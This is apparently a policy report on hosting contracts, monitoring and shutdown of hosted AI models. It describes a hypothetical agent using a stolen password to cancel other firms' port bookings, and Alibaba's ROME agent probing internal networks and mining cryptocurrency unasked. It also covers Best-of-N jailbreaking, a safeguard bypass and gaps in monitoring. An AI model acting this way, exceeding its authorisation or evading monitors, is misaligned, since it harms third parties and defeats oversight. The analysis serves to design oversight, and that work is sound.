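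Suppose the freight company's agent uses an OpenAI model on these servers, and the port operator brings CoreWeave proof of the intrusion. AWS's standard terms would let AWS suspend service on that evidence. CoreWeave could forward the evidence to OpenAI, but it would have no right to stop the servers until a court or a suitable regulator ordered it to, and an official's informal request would not be enough. If police obtained an order, CoreWeave would have to cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to challenge it, and use its best efforts to restore the service as soon as possible.

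The agreement expressly denies CoreWeave the right to terminate if OpenAI or its users use the servers unlawfully or break CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, and it redacted the description of the claims that the indemnity covers. Like AWS's customers, OpenAI is responsible for activity on its account, but under this agreement that means it may have to pay. When OpenAI learns that a user has broken the rules, it must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to cut that user off within a commercially reasonable time, whereas AWS's customers must do so immediately.

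Ending the contract would take even longer. CoreWeave can terminate for other material breaches, but only after a notice period whose length it redacted, and OpenAI can get an extension if it is working to fix the breach. After termination, CoreWeave generally has to keep the servers running for a further period, also redacted, and give at least two weeks' written notice of the final date. These terms are sensible for moving a huge computing operation to another supplier, but they are much too slow for stopping an agent.

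If CoreWeave shut down the model despite these terms, its liability might be much greater than AWS's. The agreement excludes liability for lost revenue and caps other damages at an amount that CoreWeave redacted, but neither protection covers wilful misconduct or gross negligence. OpenAI could argue that a deliberate, forbidden shutdown was wilful misconduct and claim all the revenue it lost. A court might be lenient if CoreWeave had honestly tried to prevent a disaster, but CoreWeave's managers would have to decide in the first hour whether to rely on that. They would probably know little about the disaster, since the agreement also forbids them to look at OpenAI's data except where the law requires it.

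A developer has decent reasons to insist on such terms. A host that can cut off a service whenever it feels uneasy endangers everyone who depends on that service, and a host that cannot see the workload will often worry about the wrong things. The agreement leaves the decision with the company that understands the model. It also works well if OpenAI loses control of its own machines, because OpenAI can ask CoreWeave to suspend them. But if OpenAI does not believe there is a problem, or believes there is one and prefers to keep going, CoreWeave can do nothing without an order from outside.

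It is unclear how typical this is. CoreWeave has also filed a redacted contract with Meta, but most developers' hosting contracts are private. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they include a chip lease and financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip maker Broadcom, with prices and revenue targets blacked out, as well as leases for two of Anthropic's offices. None of the exhibits is a contract for hosting Claude, so the public cannot look up the terms on which a cloud provider could switch the model off.

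### The Colossus lease

Anthropic's most discussed hosting contract is not public. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns the data centre and also develops Grok, a competitor to Claude. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had kept a right to "reclaim the compute" if Claude did anything to "harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduced the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

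If the contract contains this right, it would be the broadest power over a frontier model that any host is known to hold. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the press release did not include the right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Nothing published since has settled the question.

SpaceX's prospectus, filed on 20 May, is better evidence. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and a second site, Colossus II. Either party may terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic keeps ownership of its AI models and data, according to another passage in *how long is anthropics lease with spacex opinions vary* (2026), so SpaceX could take back its machines but not Claude.

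The prospectus gives a commercial reason for the flexibility. The arrangement lets SpaceX earn money from idle capacity while "still permitting reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives" (quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*, 2026). Musk gave a similar reason in posts collected in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He said SpaceX had asked for a short deal because it might need the compute back. He was worried about a shortage of chips and did not mention harm to humanity in those posts.

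According to Reuters, Musk said the deal was a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". His account of the dates differed from the prospectus, which had not mentioned the 180 days. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* calculated the stakes for investors as $45 billion over three years, or at most $7.5 billion if the lease ended after six months.

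Anthropic's autumn filings gave later dates. By then there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, interprets the documents to mean that a party can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March 2027 on the other. Musk's 180 days would have ended on 30 October if counted from the original agreement of 3 May. The period may have started later, or the companies may have changed the terms, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on his posts for the contract's wording.

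The wording of SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic could have become public through an SEC filing. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SEC staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the agreement, and cited a rule that exempts ordinary contracts unless the business substantially depends on them. SpaceX based its case for leaving the agreements unfiled on the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The 90-day exit is therefore part of the reason nobody can check whether the agreements include a right to act sooner.

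The 90-day clause, the payments and Anthropic's ownership of its models are therefore documented, but the only evidence for a right to reclaim the machines because of harm is Musk's assertion. That right may still exist, because a prospectus summarises the terms that matter to investors and can leave out a routine suspension clause like AWS's. Musk may have been overstating a clause of that kind. But the CoreWeave agreement shows that a large developer can negotiate such a clause away, and one party cannot normally add a term to a signed contract through a public post.

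Ninety days' notice is too slow for an emergency like the freight company's, whose agent cancelled other firms' bookings in an afternoon. In early December 2026, SpaceX cannot yet give that notice. If it gave notice at the first opportunity in January, Anthropic would have until early April to leave the first set of machines and until the end of May to leave the second, and Claude could keep running on them until then. After the notice period, Anthropic could run the same weights on machines it rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

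The clause gives SpaceX some leverage, since Anthropic would have to replace a great deal of computing power. But SpaceX could also lose a lot of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors note that one customer accounted for 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and that Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. They also expect Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity first because it costs more than the rest, which would make a threat to withdraw it much less effective.

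SpaceX owns the machines and could presumably switch them off immediately, whatever the contract says, and argue about damages later. Anthropic's head of computing said in May that Colossus would run Claude for users, so a shutdown would affect them at once. Few people at SpaceX could prevent a shutdown if Musk wanted one. He can decide any question that needs a shareholder vote, including the election of most of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

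"Harm humanity" would also be a poor trigger if it were in the contract. The intrusion at the port harmed some shipping firms, but a lawyer for Anthropic could easily argue that it didn't harm humanity. The owner of a competing model could also use the phrase as an excuse to shut Claude down over an answer he disliked. The people on duty could apply AWS's test, which is whether there is a security risk to a third party.

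The table compares the contracts. Italics mark terms that the companies redacted or have not published.

| Contract | What lets the host stop the service | Notice | Scope | Stored data | Wrongful suspension | A model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Customer Agreement | Security risk to anyone, danger to systems, possible liability or fraud, breach, non-payment, insolvency | Suspension takes effect on notice; 30 days to terminate without cause | Any part or all of the services | Kept for 30 days after ordinary termination; no such promise after termination for cause | The customer bears most of the loss; 12-month cap on other claims | Not named, but the customer is responsible for all activity under its account |
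| Google Cloud terms and policies | Policy breach, late payment; termination for a breach that the customer has not cured or cannot cure | None in an emergency | One project, or all or part of the services | Check the signed terms | Most appeals answered within two business days; check the signed terms for damages | Counts if it breaches the acceptable use policy |
| Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement | Unauthorised access to customer data, ignored infringement claim, non-payment, breach of policy or terms | Advance notice unless the need is immediate; 30 days for non-payment | The minimum necessary part | Microsoft may delete it if the customer has not fixed the problem after 60 days | Direct damages only, up to 12 months' fees | Counts if it breaches the acceptable use policy |
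| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Binding legal order, agreed outage, event beyond CoreWeave's control, non-payment, OpenAI's request | Immediate notice of the cause; periods for non-payment and breach *redacted* | OpenAI's access to the servers, for the shortest time required | CoreWeave retains none, and clears servers before reusing them | Cap *redacted*; no cap for wilful misconduct or gross negligence | Gives no right to suspend or terminate, even if the use is unlawful; indemnity *redacted* |
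| SpaceX and Anthropic (Colossus) | Either party may end the lease; Musk asserts a further right in case of harm; suspension clause *unpublished* | 90 days, starting in January 2027 at the earliest | Each of the two agreements | Anthropic owns its models and data; deletion terms *unpublished* | *Unpublished* | *Unpublished* |

### When a developer wants a cloud to withdraw its model

A developer that serves its own model from rented machines can stop without anyone's permission, but it must still pay for the machines. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to three clouds and owes the money even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The payments fall due as the clouds deliver the machines. If Anthropic halted Claude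 for a month, it would lose that month's revenue and still have to pay for the processors.

On a managed model service such as Bedrock, the developer has to ask the cloud provider to withdraw a model. AWS's distribution agreement with the developer determines whether AWS must comply and how fast. Anthropic did not include such an agreement among the exhibits that Rijo lists. AWS's promises to its own customers are better evidence, because they show how much freedom it has kept to comply with a developer's request.

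AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" that a customer is using in a generally available service. It could argue that one model among dozens on Bedrock is not material, though a company whose booking system depends on that model would disagree. AWS does not have to give the full notice when it must address an emergency or a risk of harm to its services or itself, when it loses a licence to third-party intellectual property, or when it must comply with the law.

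If a developer reported a dangerous fault in its model's weights, AWS would have a good case for calling the situation an emergency. If the developer also ended AWS's licence to the model, AWS could rely on that too. AWS would then have to give customers only as much notice as was reasonably practicable, which in a real emergency might be none.

A harsher provision lets AWS terminate a customer's entire agreement immediately if its relationship with a partner that supplies technology for its services ends, or if the partner requires AWS to change how it provides that technology. This suggests that AWS expects some partners to have the power to insist on changes. AWS would hardly need to close the freight company's whole account to remove one model, but the clause makes it hard for a customer to argue that AWS promised to keep a partner's product running against the partner's wishes.

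After a withdrawal, the freight company would still have its AWS account and could switch to a different model. It would have little claim to compensation for bookings it missed in the meantime, because the exclusions for unavailability and lost profits apply here too. The developer's terms may apply alongside AWS's, so the company would need to read both to find out whether either owes it a refund.

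Microsoft owes its customers even less in some cases. It can discontinue a preview, a product released for trial, at any time without notice. According to a reseller's copy of the Microsoft Customer Agreement, Microsoft accepts no responsibility or liability for other companies' products. A customer whose hosted model is one of those products would have to complain to the developer.

Microsoft also warns in its product terms that its online services are not designed for any use in which an interruption could kill or seriously injure someone. A hospital that relies on a hosted model for urgent decisions therefore has to arrange its own fallback in advance. Otherwise, the developer and the cloud provider may hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model because patients depend on it.

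## Who can see that a model is misbehaving

AWS may suspend a customer whose use of its services endangers an outsider, but someone first has to notice the danger and tell AWS. Each party in a hosting arrangement sees a different part of what a model does, and privacy promises limit what they can show each other. Companies are still working out who should watch the models. AWS and Anthropic, for example, changed the arrangement for Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock twice within six months of its launch.

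### What each party sees

When the freight company's agent breaks into the port's system, the model takes part by exchanging messages with the agent's program. The program sends the model the email with the password, the model replies with a request to log in, and the messages continue until the bookings are gone. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the program normally resends the whole conversation each time. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text might show that the model recognised the password as someone else's, although written reasoning is not a complete account of why a model acts.

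The operator that serves a model handles its prompts, outputs and reasoning. A developer that runs its own service can therefore examine them, at least until it deletes them. The developer of a model on Bedrock or in an isolated deployment normally receives none of this text. Even the full text doesn't record what happens outside the conversation. For example, it may include a port website's confirmation that a booking was cancelled, but it won't show that the ship left Rotterdam half empty a week later.

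A host that only rents out machines knows its customers mainly through their account details. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal article on what governments could make such companies report, describes an American rule proposed in January 2024 for foreigners who train large models. Cloud providers would have had to report each customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, which identify the customer's internet connections. A host can also see how hard its machines are working and which outside addresses they exchange data with, though encryption can hide the contents.

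The model's host may not have the most useful network records. When an agent manages container bookings at a shipping port, for example, the agent's program connects to the port's systems, usually from another firm's servers. The host sees only requests coming in and replies going out, and these look the same whether the agent is booking containers or cancelling them.

The freight company has the agent's logs and can see what the agent did in the company's systems, but a firm with hundreds of agents may read the logs only when something breaks. The port operator has the clearest evidence of harm but doesn't know that a model caused it, let alone which model or where it runs.

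| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | What might alert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs its own service | Prompts, outputs and reasoning; patterns across customers, if it keeps records | Effects outside the conversation | A classifier; the same odd behaviour at several customers |
| Developer whose model runs on Bedrock or in an isolated deployment | Its own tests of the model | Customers' prompts, outputs and accounts | A report from the serving operator, a customer or an outsider |
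| AWS, as serving operator on Bedrock | Accounts and numbers of requests; stored prompts and outputs, where the rules for the model allow | Effects outside the conversation; the details of the model's training | A classifier; a complaint |
| Host that only rents out machines | Identity, billing, machine use, network connections | Encrypted contents; often, which model is running | Unusual connections or workloads; a complaint |
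| Customer | The agent's actions, logs and results | The same fault at other companies | Errors; its own security tools |
| Affected outsider | The damage, and records of access to its own systems | Whether a model was responsible, and whose | The damage itself |

### A firewall alert at Alibaba

The first warning that a model is misbehaving can come from the infrastructure it runs on. The Chinese technology company Alibaba used its own cloud to train ROME, an agent that writes code and uses software tools. According to the company's technical report on ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which checks connections to and from servers, raised a burst of alerts about the training machines. The alerts covered attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

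The researchers first thought this was an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an intruder. When the alerts continued, they compared the times of the alerts with their records of the training runs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

The firewall team could tell that something was wrong but not that a model was causing it. The researchers had records that would identify the model, but no reason to search them until the alerts arrived. Matching the alerts to the records was fairly easy because one corporate group owned both the cloud and the model. If a separate company had owned the cloud, it would have had to send its alerts to the developer, and the developer would have had to be willing to check its records. A list of times and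 destinations would have been enough to start with, and a host can supply that without reading any prompts.

This is Alibaba's own account, and it concerns a model in training. A firewall may provide much less evidence of misbehavior once an agent is working in a business. The freight company's computers connect to ports every day, and a login with a valid password looks like any other login. A person or software has to read the text to find out what the agent is doing there.

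### Why checking one request at a time is not enough

A classifier can reject a plainly dangerous request as it passes through, without anyone storing it. It does worse when the danger lies in a pattern across several requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work.

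If a classifier stops 99 per cent of such attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 variations has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The failed attempts are an obvious warning to anyone who has a record of them. A serving operator could catch a careless attacker by counting rejections on each account, without keeping any text. But if the attacker spreads the attempts across fifty accounts, each has only about six rejections, and the operator needs the text to see that they are all versions of the same prompt.

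AI agents make it easier to split an attack into small tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent given one small task may send requests that look like routine maintenance. Stolen keys cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time.

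Stored records matter less for detecting the freight company's agent while it is misbehaving, because its program sends the whole conversation with each request. A single late request may therefore contain the email, the password and the first cancellations. Stored records matter much more for finding out whether the fault is in the weights, which requires comparing this agent with agents at other companies, perhaps using records made weeks apart. A developer or host will want evidence from more than one customer before revoking a model.

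OpenAI accepts in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions. The announcement was meant to reassure customers who do not want OpenAI to keep any of their data. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to say that checking single requests was enough, so the fact that it agrees with Anthropic is some evidence that the concern is sound.

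How long to keep the records is less clear. Anthropic chose 30 days for its most capable models, but Help Net Security notes that the company argues only for "a meaningful period of time", not for 30 days specifically. An attacker could spread an operation over two months, longer than those records would last. Records also help only if someone examines them in time. OpenAI was late to discover that its own agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

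### Who could watch Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock

Bedrock customers choose a retention mode, which controls what AWS may keep. They can set it for a whole account or, on one of Bedrock's two endpoints, for a single project. The mode applies only in the region where they set it. Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock refuses requests from a customer whose mode is below it, so a customer cannot use Claude Fable 5 unmonitored just by switching retention off. The table gives the modes as AWS's *Data retention* describes them, along with the June version of one mode that has since changed.

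| Mode | What AWS keeps | Who can examine it | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing | Nobody | Blocked, unless the customer has approval for zero data retention on that model |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy calls for | AWS, without the human review that some models require | Blocked |
| aws_review | Prompts and outputs of models that require human review, for up to 30 days | AWS | Available |
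| provider_data_share | In June 2026, prompts and outputs to share with the developer; now the same as aws_review | In June 2026, the developer; now AWS | Available |

Before Fable 5, data from Claude models on Bedrock stayed with AWS, and Anthropic never saw it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. This was a large part of Bedrock's appeal to companies with strict security departments. It also meant that Anthropic depended on others to tell it if Claude misbehaved there.

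On 9 June 2026, AWS launched Fable 5 and made provider_data_share compulsory for it. Anthropic required all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater capability to be stored for 30 days, with human review. AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". The rule let Anthropic look for misbehaviour on Bedrock and compare it with what it saw on its own service, and no later arrangement has let it see as much.

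Anthropic still could not see some of the answers customers received. When Fable 5's safety classifiers decline a request, a customer can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* applied the older model's rules to those answers, so AWS neither kept them nor passed them to Anthropic. Anthropic could have seen that Fable 5 had declined a suspicious request, but not how Opus answered it.

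The two companies also contradicted each other about where the data went. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in your AWS environment". AWS ran the service and repeated in its documentation that it shared the data with Anthropic, so its account is more credible. But customers had Fable 5 for only three days before AWS revoked access on 12 June for unrelated reasons, and it is unclear how much data Anthropic received. A security team planning for an incident that week could not have been sure whether Anthropic was watching.

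By early September, AWS had taken over the review. In its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.1, AWS required the aws_review mode, under which it keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and Amazon staff do any human review. AWS has not said when after the June launch the change took place. The older provider_data_share setting still exists but no longer sends anything to the developer.

According to AWS, automated systems examine all stored traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. This staff access is one of the exceptions to Bedrock's zero operator access. AWS calls the automated checks "offline", meaning they run on stored records and not while the customer waits for an answer. They may show that an agent has broken into a port, but they are not built to prevent the break-in.

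AWS can act on what it finds by blocking the account and revoking the model, but it is less able to judge the cause. An AWS reviewer who reads that Claude used a stranger's password may not know whether Anthropic has seen the same thing in testing or with other customers. The rule against sharing covers customers' content, so AWS could presumably tell Anthropic in general terms that several agents had begun to use stolen passwords, but the retention rules do not require it to do so.

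Finding all the records may also take time. If a customer uses cross-region inference, AWS stores the prompts and outputs in the region that processed each request, so one agent's history can be spread across several regions. InfoQ reported in June that Bedrock's newer endpoint recorded its activity under a different name from the older one, so a customer's security tools could miss a change of retention mode unless someone had configured them to check the new name.

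Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS and holds the retained data itself. According to Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. If the freight company bought Claude this way, a reviewer at Anthropic might see the break-in, whereas on Bedrock the reviewer would work for Amazon.

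### Flags that go to the customer

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to both arrangements, because rules or contracts often restrict who may see their data. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a system that leaves the records and alerts with the customer, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including major American banks.

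Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) stores prompts and outputs in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security staff collect the alert and look up the conversations, which neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock, AWS runs the automated systems and all of the data stays in its environment.

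EFS was not ready in September, and in the meantime Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. On Bedrock, this arrangement runs until 31 December 2026. Classifiers could still check each request, but there were no stored records to search for patterns. Some of the largest and most heavily regulated users of a frontier model were therefore probably monitored less that autumn than an ordinary company on Bedrock, because they had negotiated more privacy.

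Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that a public beta now let business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. AWS's review still applies to customers outside the beta.

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know at once, and its own staff can tell better than anyone at Anthropic whether an employee in Singapore really made the requests sent with it. The same is true when an agent starts deleting the bank's files. Pogorelec reports that the monitoring is also meant to catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an outside system.

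The alert system works much less well when the customer gains from the misbehaviour. Suppose the freight company qualifies for EFS and the system flags its agent's break-in at the port. The alert goes to the company, which has just got space for its forty containers. If its manager leaves the alert until Monday, nobody at AWS or Anthropic will read about the break-in over the weekend. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to monitor the alerts themselves. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a mid-sized freight company may have only one security manager, who can't always be on duty.

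Under EFS, the customer also holds the evidence. The port operator would have to ask the freight company for the records or get a court to order their release, and by then the company might have deleted them. Under AWS's review, a host with no stake in the bookings keeps its own copy of the conversation for up to 30 days. Limiting EFS to approved organisations reduces the risk of deletion, because a regulated bank has more to lose by destroying records than a company set up last week.

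A fault in the model's weights is the hardest problem to detect under EFS. If Claude starts to misuse passwords at ten companies, each company's security team may receive one alert and mistake it for a local problem. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to customers, who decide what to do next. Unless customers report what they find, Anthropic may be the last to learn of the fault, even though it is the only company that could repair the model.

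OpenAI has taken a different approach on its own service. Its Private Safety Processing, previewed on 19 August, also looks for patterns across interactions while preserving zero data retention. OpenAI says customers must provide storage that they control. But Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI would learn little about a particular conversation from such a signal, but similar signals from ten unconnected customers in a week would give it grounds to investigate the model. This seems a better design for deciding on a halt, provided the signal identifies the model version and the kind of behaviour.

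### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock are subject to a lighter rule. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and examines it with automated systems. AWS does not share these records with OpenAI, and eligible customers can ask for zero data retention. The rule does not cover the open-weight gpt-oss models.

This is much better for privacy, since AWS discards the great majority of ordinary conversations. It may also be enough for a single runaway agent. If a classifier flags one of the later requests in the freight company's break-in, that request should contain most of the conversation.

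AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, but for OpenAI models it keeps only the requests that the classifier flags as suspicious. This difference matters when the classifier misses an attack. Suppose AWS learns of a new way to make agents steal passwords, which the classifier had not recognised. It can search the past 30 days of Fable 5 traffic for earlier cases. For an OpenAI model, it could improve the classifier to detect later attempts, but it couldn't find out how many customers the attack had already affected.

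### Privacy and the limits of compulsory monitoring

There is a reasonable case for having hosts do more of the monitoring, because they are independent of the developer, serve many customers, and can stop the machines. A misbehaving agent would also find it harder to tamper with the host's network records than with logs on the server where it runs. Lu notes that governments find computing power attractive to regulate because it is measurable and a few companies control most of it.

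Customers' reaction to Fable 5 showed the burden this can create. According to InfoQ, the June rule meant that a regulated company needed new data-protection agreements, a revised list of the firms that process its data, and a new legal justification for every use of the model. Hospitals with an AWS agreement covering patient records might have needed another with Anthropic. A German user called the rule a deal breaker. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, a cloud security researcher complained that AWS had given up its neutrality and become a mere channel to Anthropic.

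These customers objected more to who did the review than to the review itself, as Help Net Security observed of the firms that helped design EFS. Giving the job to AWS resolved the complaint about involving an extra company. It did less to reassure Europeans who worried that American authorities could demand the records, since Amazon is also an American company. Stored prompts are also valuable to thieves, wherever they are kept.

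A government could order hosts to monitor, but in the United States the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government, would limit some such orders. The amendment does not normally restrict a private company that checks its own service for its own reasons, so AWS's review of Fable 5 probably does not violate it. But Lu argues that a court may treat a cloud provider as the government's agent if the provider has no purpose of its own for examining customers' data. A law that made AWS read prompts solely for the state could therefore turn the company's review into a government search.

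Courts have often held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. Lu thinks this doctrine may cover records of how much computing a customer uses, but not encrypted content. She argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private, because they have taken deliberate steps to hide it even from the company that stores it.

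A customer can also consent. In Lu's view, accepting a provider's terms may count as consent, depending on how specific and clear the terms are. By that standard, Bedrock's aws_review mode does much better than a sentence deep in a standard contract, because the customer has to choose a setting whose documentation explains that AWS will store prompts and may have people read them. However, agreeing to a review by AWS is not the same as agreeing to a police search.

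Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as expression, and Lu argues that forcing a provider to write tools that decrypt its customers' data would probably be compelled speech. She also sees a problem with making providers give subjective assessments, such as whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The 2024 proposal came close to requiring such assessments, because it covered models that could aid malicious cyber activity but didn't make clear how to identify them. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025.

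These are a legal scholar's predictions, and courts could disagree, particularly in an emergency or when investigators have a warrant for one account. If Lu is right, the government has its strongest legal case when it asks for objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Such figures could reveal a large undeclared training run. They would be little help in detecting the freight company's agent, because it needed only a few minutes of computing to empty a ship.

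## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 from several clouds

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, from all customers worldwide on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5. The American government had just put both models under export controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never used such controls to stop a commercial model already in public use.

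Officials were worried that hackers would misuse the model, not that the model would misbehave. But the halt still had to pass from a government to a developer, then to cloud providers and resellers, and several of them left timestamps. The times below are Eastern, four hours behind UTC, which many status pages use.

### From Amazon's report to the government's letter

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way past the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the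 next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

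The only sources for the 90-minute deadline are people close to Anthropic, though many outlets repeated it. According to Daily Sabah, the company had that long before it would face licensing restrictions, which makes the deadline a threat and not yet a legal order. It would have expired at 2:30 pm, and the models were still running more than seven hours later, so this case is not evidence that a company can withdraw a model in 90 minutes.

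The legal order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Why an order about foreigners stopped the model for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). It did not order Anthropic to shut the models down. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export, so the letter covered a Canadian working in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also warned of criminal and civil penalties.

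Anthropic could not separate these people from everyone else, because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address does not show the citizenship of the person typing. Checking nationality is harder still with an agent like the freight company's program, which uses one key to send requests for clerks in several countries. On Bedrock, Anthropic normally doesn't know who the customers are.

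An order naming a single customer would have been much easier to obey. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it quickly did so, according to a source close to Anthropic whom Herrera and Nolan quote. An order to halt a model should describe its target in terms the serving operator can check, such as accounts, organisations or model versions, because otherwise the safest way to comply may be to cut off everyone.

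The government's legal authority was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic also objected to the order but complied the same evening.

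Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, not to the cloud providers. AWS acted because Anthropic asked it to. AWS's standard terms gave its customers little ground to complain.

### The evening of the cut-off

Anthropic announced on its status page at 8:50 pm that it had suspended access, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). But Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 at 9:01. He wrote a script that sent "hi" to Anthropic's own endpoint about once a minute. Fable 5 answered just before 9:58, but at 9:59 he got an error message that recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

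Willison's account lost access to the model four hours and 38 minutes after the letter and 69 minutes after Anthropic announced the halt. The company may have turned the model off gradually, so other customers could have lost it sooner. Anthropic probably spent part of the delay arguing with officials, because Amodei and his colleagues were still talking to them after learning that the controls were coming. Anthropic has not said when it decided to turn the model off, so outsiders cannot tell how long the technical work took.

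AWS posted its notice at 9:26 pm, or 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after the letter arrived. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a copy made by a service that tracks status pages, quotes AWS as saying that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. Access may not have ended when the notice appeared, because AWS reported the request without saying that it had finished carrying it out, and Anthropic's own notice had come more than an hour before at least one customer lost access. Nobody appears to have published a test like Willison's for Bedrock.

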